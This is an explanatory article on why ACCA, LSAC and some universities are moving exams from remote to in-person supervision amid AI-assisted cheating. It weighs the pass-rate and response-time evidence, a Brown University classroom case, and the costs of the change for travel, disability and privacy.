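The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body with about 530,000 students worldwide, introduced remote exams during the pandemic. Since March 2026, it has held its scheduled exams in person in every country where it has an exam centre. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* attributes the change to concern about security "as technology evolves" and doesn't mention AI. But according to Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*, ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, concluded that the safeguards for online exams could no longer keep up with cheating methods, particularly those using AI.

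ACCA still offers remote exams in countries without a centre, and for a diploma in sustainability. It cancels the result of anyone who takes a remote exam in a different country from the one they booked, to stop people from using the exception to avoid a centre. Candidates in countries without a centre can therefore earn the same certificate through the least controlled version of the exam.

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) made a similar change in August 2026 to the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Susan Krinsky announced it in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* as a way to deter misconduct and reduce technical problems, again without naming AI. Human helpers were part of the problem. In an earlier notice, *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China*, Krinsky described businesses in mainland China that offered to help people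 cheat on the LSAT and other tests.

LSAC's strongest published figure is about *score holds*, which delay a result because of concerns about test integrity. Remote candidates were about 40% of all candidates but had most of the holds, so they were at least one and a half times as likely as candidates in centres to have a score held. However, a hold reflects only a suspicion, which a blurred camera or a dropped connection might raise.

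Universities are moving in the same direction. Topaz and Bahl (2026) report in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* that scheduled take-home finals at Princeton fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 a year later.

### What happened to the scores

When ACCA announced its change, some students said they would watch the March 2026 pass rates to see whether they fell. The rates didn't fall, and all 11 that ACCA (2026) published were within two percentage points of those for June 2025. In June 2026, pass rates for the 15 papers of the main qualification were on average half a point higher than a year earlier (ACCA, 2026; FE News, *Pass rates announced for June 2025 ACCA exam sitting*, 2025). Rates for two small specialist papers at foundation level fell by 11 and 16 points, but the rate for a third rose by 5.

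These figures can't show that remote cheating was rare, because few people took the exams remotely. In June 2025, only 2,550 of the 35,150 on-demand exams were remote, about 7%. Even if cheating had raised the remote pass rate by 20 points, the overall rate would have been only 1.5 points higher. A comparison of remote and in-centre pass rates before the change would be more informative, but ACCA doesn't seem to have published one. Neither organisation seems to have published rates of confirmed cheating before and after it moved.

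The best before-and-after evidence comes from mathematics tests. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12.2 million response times from a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use. Some of its questions are word problems, which a student can copy into a chatbot. Others require the student to read and manipulate a graph on the screen, which was much harder to hand over to an AI.

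Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, students who took the test unsupervised became 11.6% faster on word problems relative to graph problems. Students under in-person supervision showed no such change. If students had simply become quicker at word problems, or the problems had become easier, both groups should have sped up.

Estimating the share of answers that came from an AI from the fall in time requires an assumption about how much time the AI saves. If an AI halves the time a problem takes, a fall of 11.6% corresponds to help with roughly 18% of the word problems. If it cuts the time by three-quarters, the figure is about 9%. Both estimates would be too low if students also used AI on the graph problems.

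Rismanchian and colleagues also checked whether the answers were correct. Relative to graph problems, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% in supervised tests and rose by 85% in unsupervised ones. The supervised fall is uncertain and could plausibly be from 2% to 44%. A student who previously got 60% of word problems right would now get 53% right with supervision and 74% without it. The researchers think students who practise with AI learn less, and that this shows when they are supervised. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the test.

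Evidence from single classes is more dramatic but harder to interpret. In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, let students take a closed-book midterm at home. They averaged 96 out of 100, while class averages on his earlier, easier midterms had been between 65 and 80. Many gave the same roundabout proof that ChatGPT produced when he gave it the questions. Serrano then announced a supervised final, and 27 of the 86 students dropped the course or skipped the exam. The other 59 averaged 48.8. He concluded that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm.

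Defenders of the students suggested that the final was harder, that exam nerves lowered the scores, or that the take-home format had attracted weaker students. Topaz and Bahl tested these explanations with the published scores. A harder exam lowers everyone's mark but normally leaves the better students ahead, so the midterm should still have predicted the final to some extent. The correlation between the two scores was about 0.4 to 0.7 in simulated classes with such effects, but 0.06 in the real class.

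Serrano could therefore learn almost nothing from the midterm about how a student would do on the final. This could be because students hadn't written their own midterm answers, or because the final tested quite different skills. Topaz and Bahl stress that no one can tell from the scores which students had help, if any did. *Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems* (2025) reports a similar gap in a programming course, with averages of 92.6 on unsupervised checks and 62.8 on supervised exams, but the checks and exams were different kinds of task.

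Supervision also lowered scores before chatbots could answer exam questions. Topaz and Bahl cite a study by Dendir and Maxwell of 648 students in two online courses, in which average scores were 10 to 20 points lower with webcam proctoring than in earlier classes without it. A review of 49 studies of ability tests found a smaller difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If scores fall under supervision today, part of the fall could come from preventing cheating that doesn't involve AI, or from the stress of being watched.

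### Travel, disability and privacy

In-person tests are hardest on people who live far from a centre. PQ magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* quotes ACCA students who complained that Devon and Cornwall had no centre and Northern Ireland had only one. One student reported a 280-mile round trip. ACCA makes no exception for students who live far from a centre if their country has centres.

LSAC makes an exception for candidates in the United States, its territories and Canada who live more than 180 miles or three hours' drive from a centre with space. LSAC's *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026) reports that 99.7% of domestic candidates in November 2025 lived within three hours of a centre and 93% within one hour. Someone just inside the limit must still drive up to six hours on the day of the test or pay for a hotel.

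Ms. JD's opinion piece *No Room for Flexibility* argues that remote testing opened law school to more people. It cites 2020, when a shortfall in applicants shrank by nearly 60% after students received their scores from the first remote LSAT. But the pandemic had stopped in-person testing, so the figures compare a remote test with no test. They don't show how many people would drop out if they had to travel to a test centre.

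Disabled candidates may need the equipment that supervisors look for. A modern hearing aid can receive sound from a phone, just like an earpiece. A deaf person may read captions on a screen or through glasses, or use a sign-language interpreter, who relays every question and answer. A general ban on wearable electronics would exclude some of these people, and an invigilator who doesn't recognise a hearing aid may accuse its wearer during an exam. Even ordinary glasses can attract attention. Students in Guangdong said that invigilators were checking black-framed glasses especially closely.

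Examiners can avoid many of these problems by approving the equipment in advance or providing it themselves. LSAT centres offer screen-reading, magnification and voice-recognition software on their own computers, so candidates don't have to bring devices that staff would need to inspect. If a candidate needs different software, LSAC assesses whether it creates a security risk, and may then let them use it in a remote test. Candidates who need a human reader also test remotely, because two people talking would disturb the other candidates in the room.

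ACCA instead arranges support inside its centres. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) mentions medical exceptions to the in-person rule, but ACCA's own FAQs list none. Under ACCA's *Additional Support for Exams*, an adjustment must not compromise the exam's integrity or cost an unreasonable amount, which leaves ACCA to decide how much is reasonable.

In court, the judge can appoint the interpreter or at least ensure that the interpreter works openly and has no stake in the case. The same approach would work for a job interview, with the employer supplying the captions or booking the interpreter. The verifier then controls the communication channel that the speaker needs and can block others.

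Remote proctoring saves people a journey but brings surveillance into their homes. The camera may record a bedroom, medicines on a shelf or a child who walks in. People in small or crowded homes may have no quiet room, and every interruption can look like outside help. Moving tests to a centre solves these problems for most candidates, but not for those granted exceptions. Krinsky, in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*, writes that the remaining remote candidates will face "heightened security measures" and a live human proctor. Most people who still have to let an examiner watch them at home will therefore be disabled or live in remote areas.

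An employer can keep costs down by meeting only the finalists in person, and can pay for their travel. A few finalists are also easier to accommodate individually than thousands of exam candidates. But if some candidates used AI in earlier rounds, they will already have displaced some honest applicants.

### Rehearsed answers and later work

A search can't find what someone has memorised. A job candidate can learn an AI's answers by heart and recite them in a room with no electronics. Many employers would call that good preparation, but it is a bigger problem when a witness does it. The suggested answers in *R v FGD* turned up on the complainant's phone, and no courtroom controls would have revealed them.

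Supervision makes a memorised script easier to test, because the speaker can't get new lines when the questions depart from it. Clyde & Co reports that after Jakstys failed to give satisfactory answers on various matters under cross-examination, the judge also concluded that his written statements, which others had prepared, were not really his own evidence. A script for a two-hour interview would have to anticipate every follow-up question, and a candidate who learned enough to answer them all would have acquired much of the knowledge the interviewer wants to test.

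The control also lasts only as long as the session. An accountant who passes every exam in a test centre can still let a chatbot write the first client report, and a programmer hired after an in-person interview may work from home, where nobody checks for a second screen. That may not matter if the employer allows AI. If the job requires the person's own judgement, the employer can arrange more meetings in person, but each one requires another journey and shows only what the employee can do in that room.
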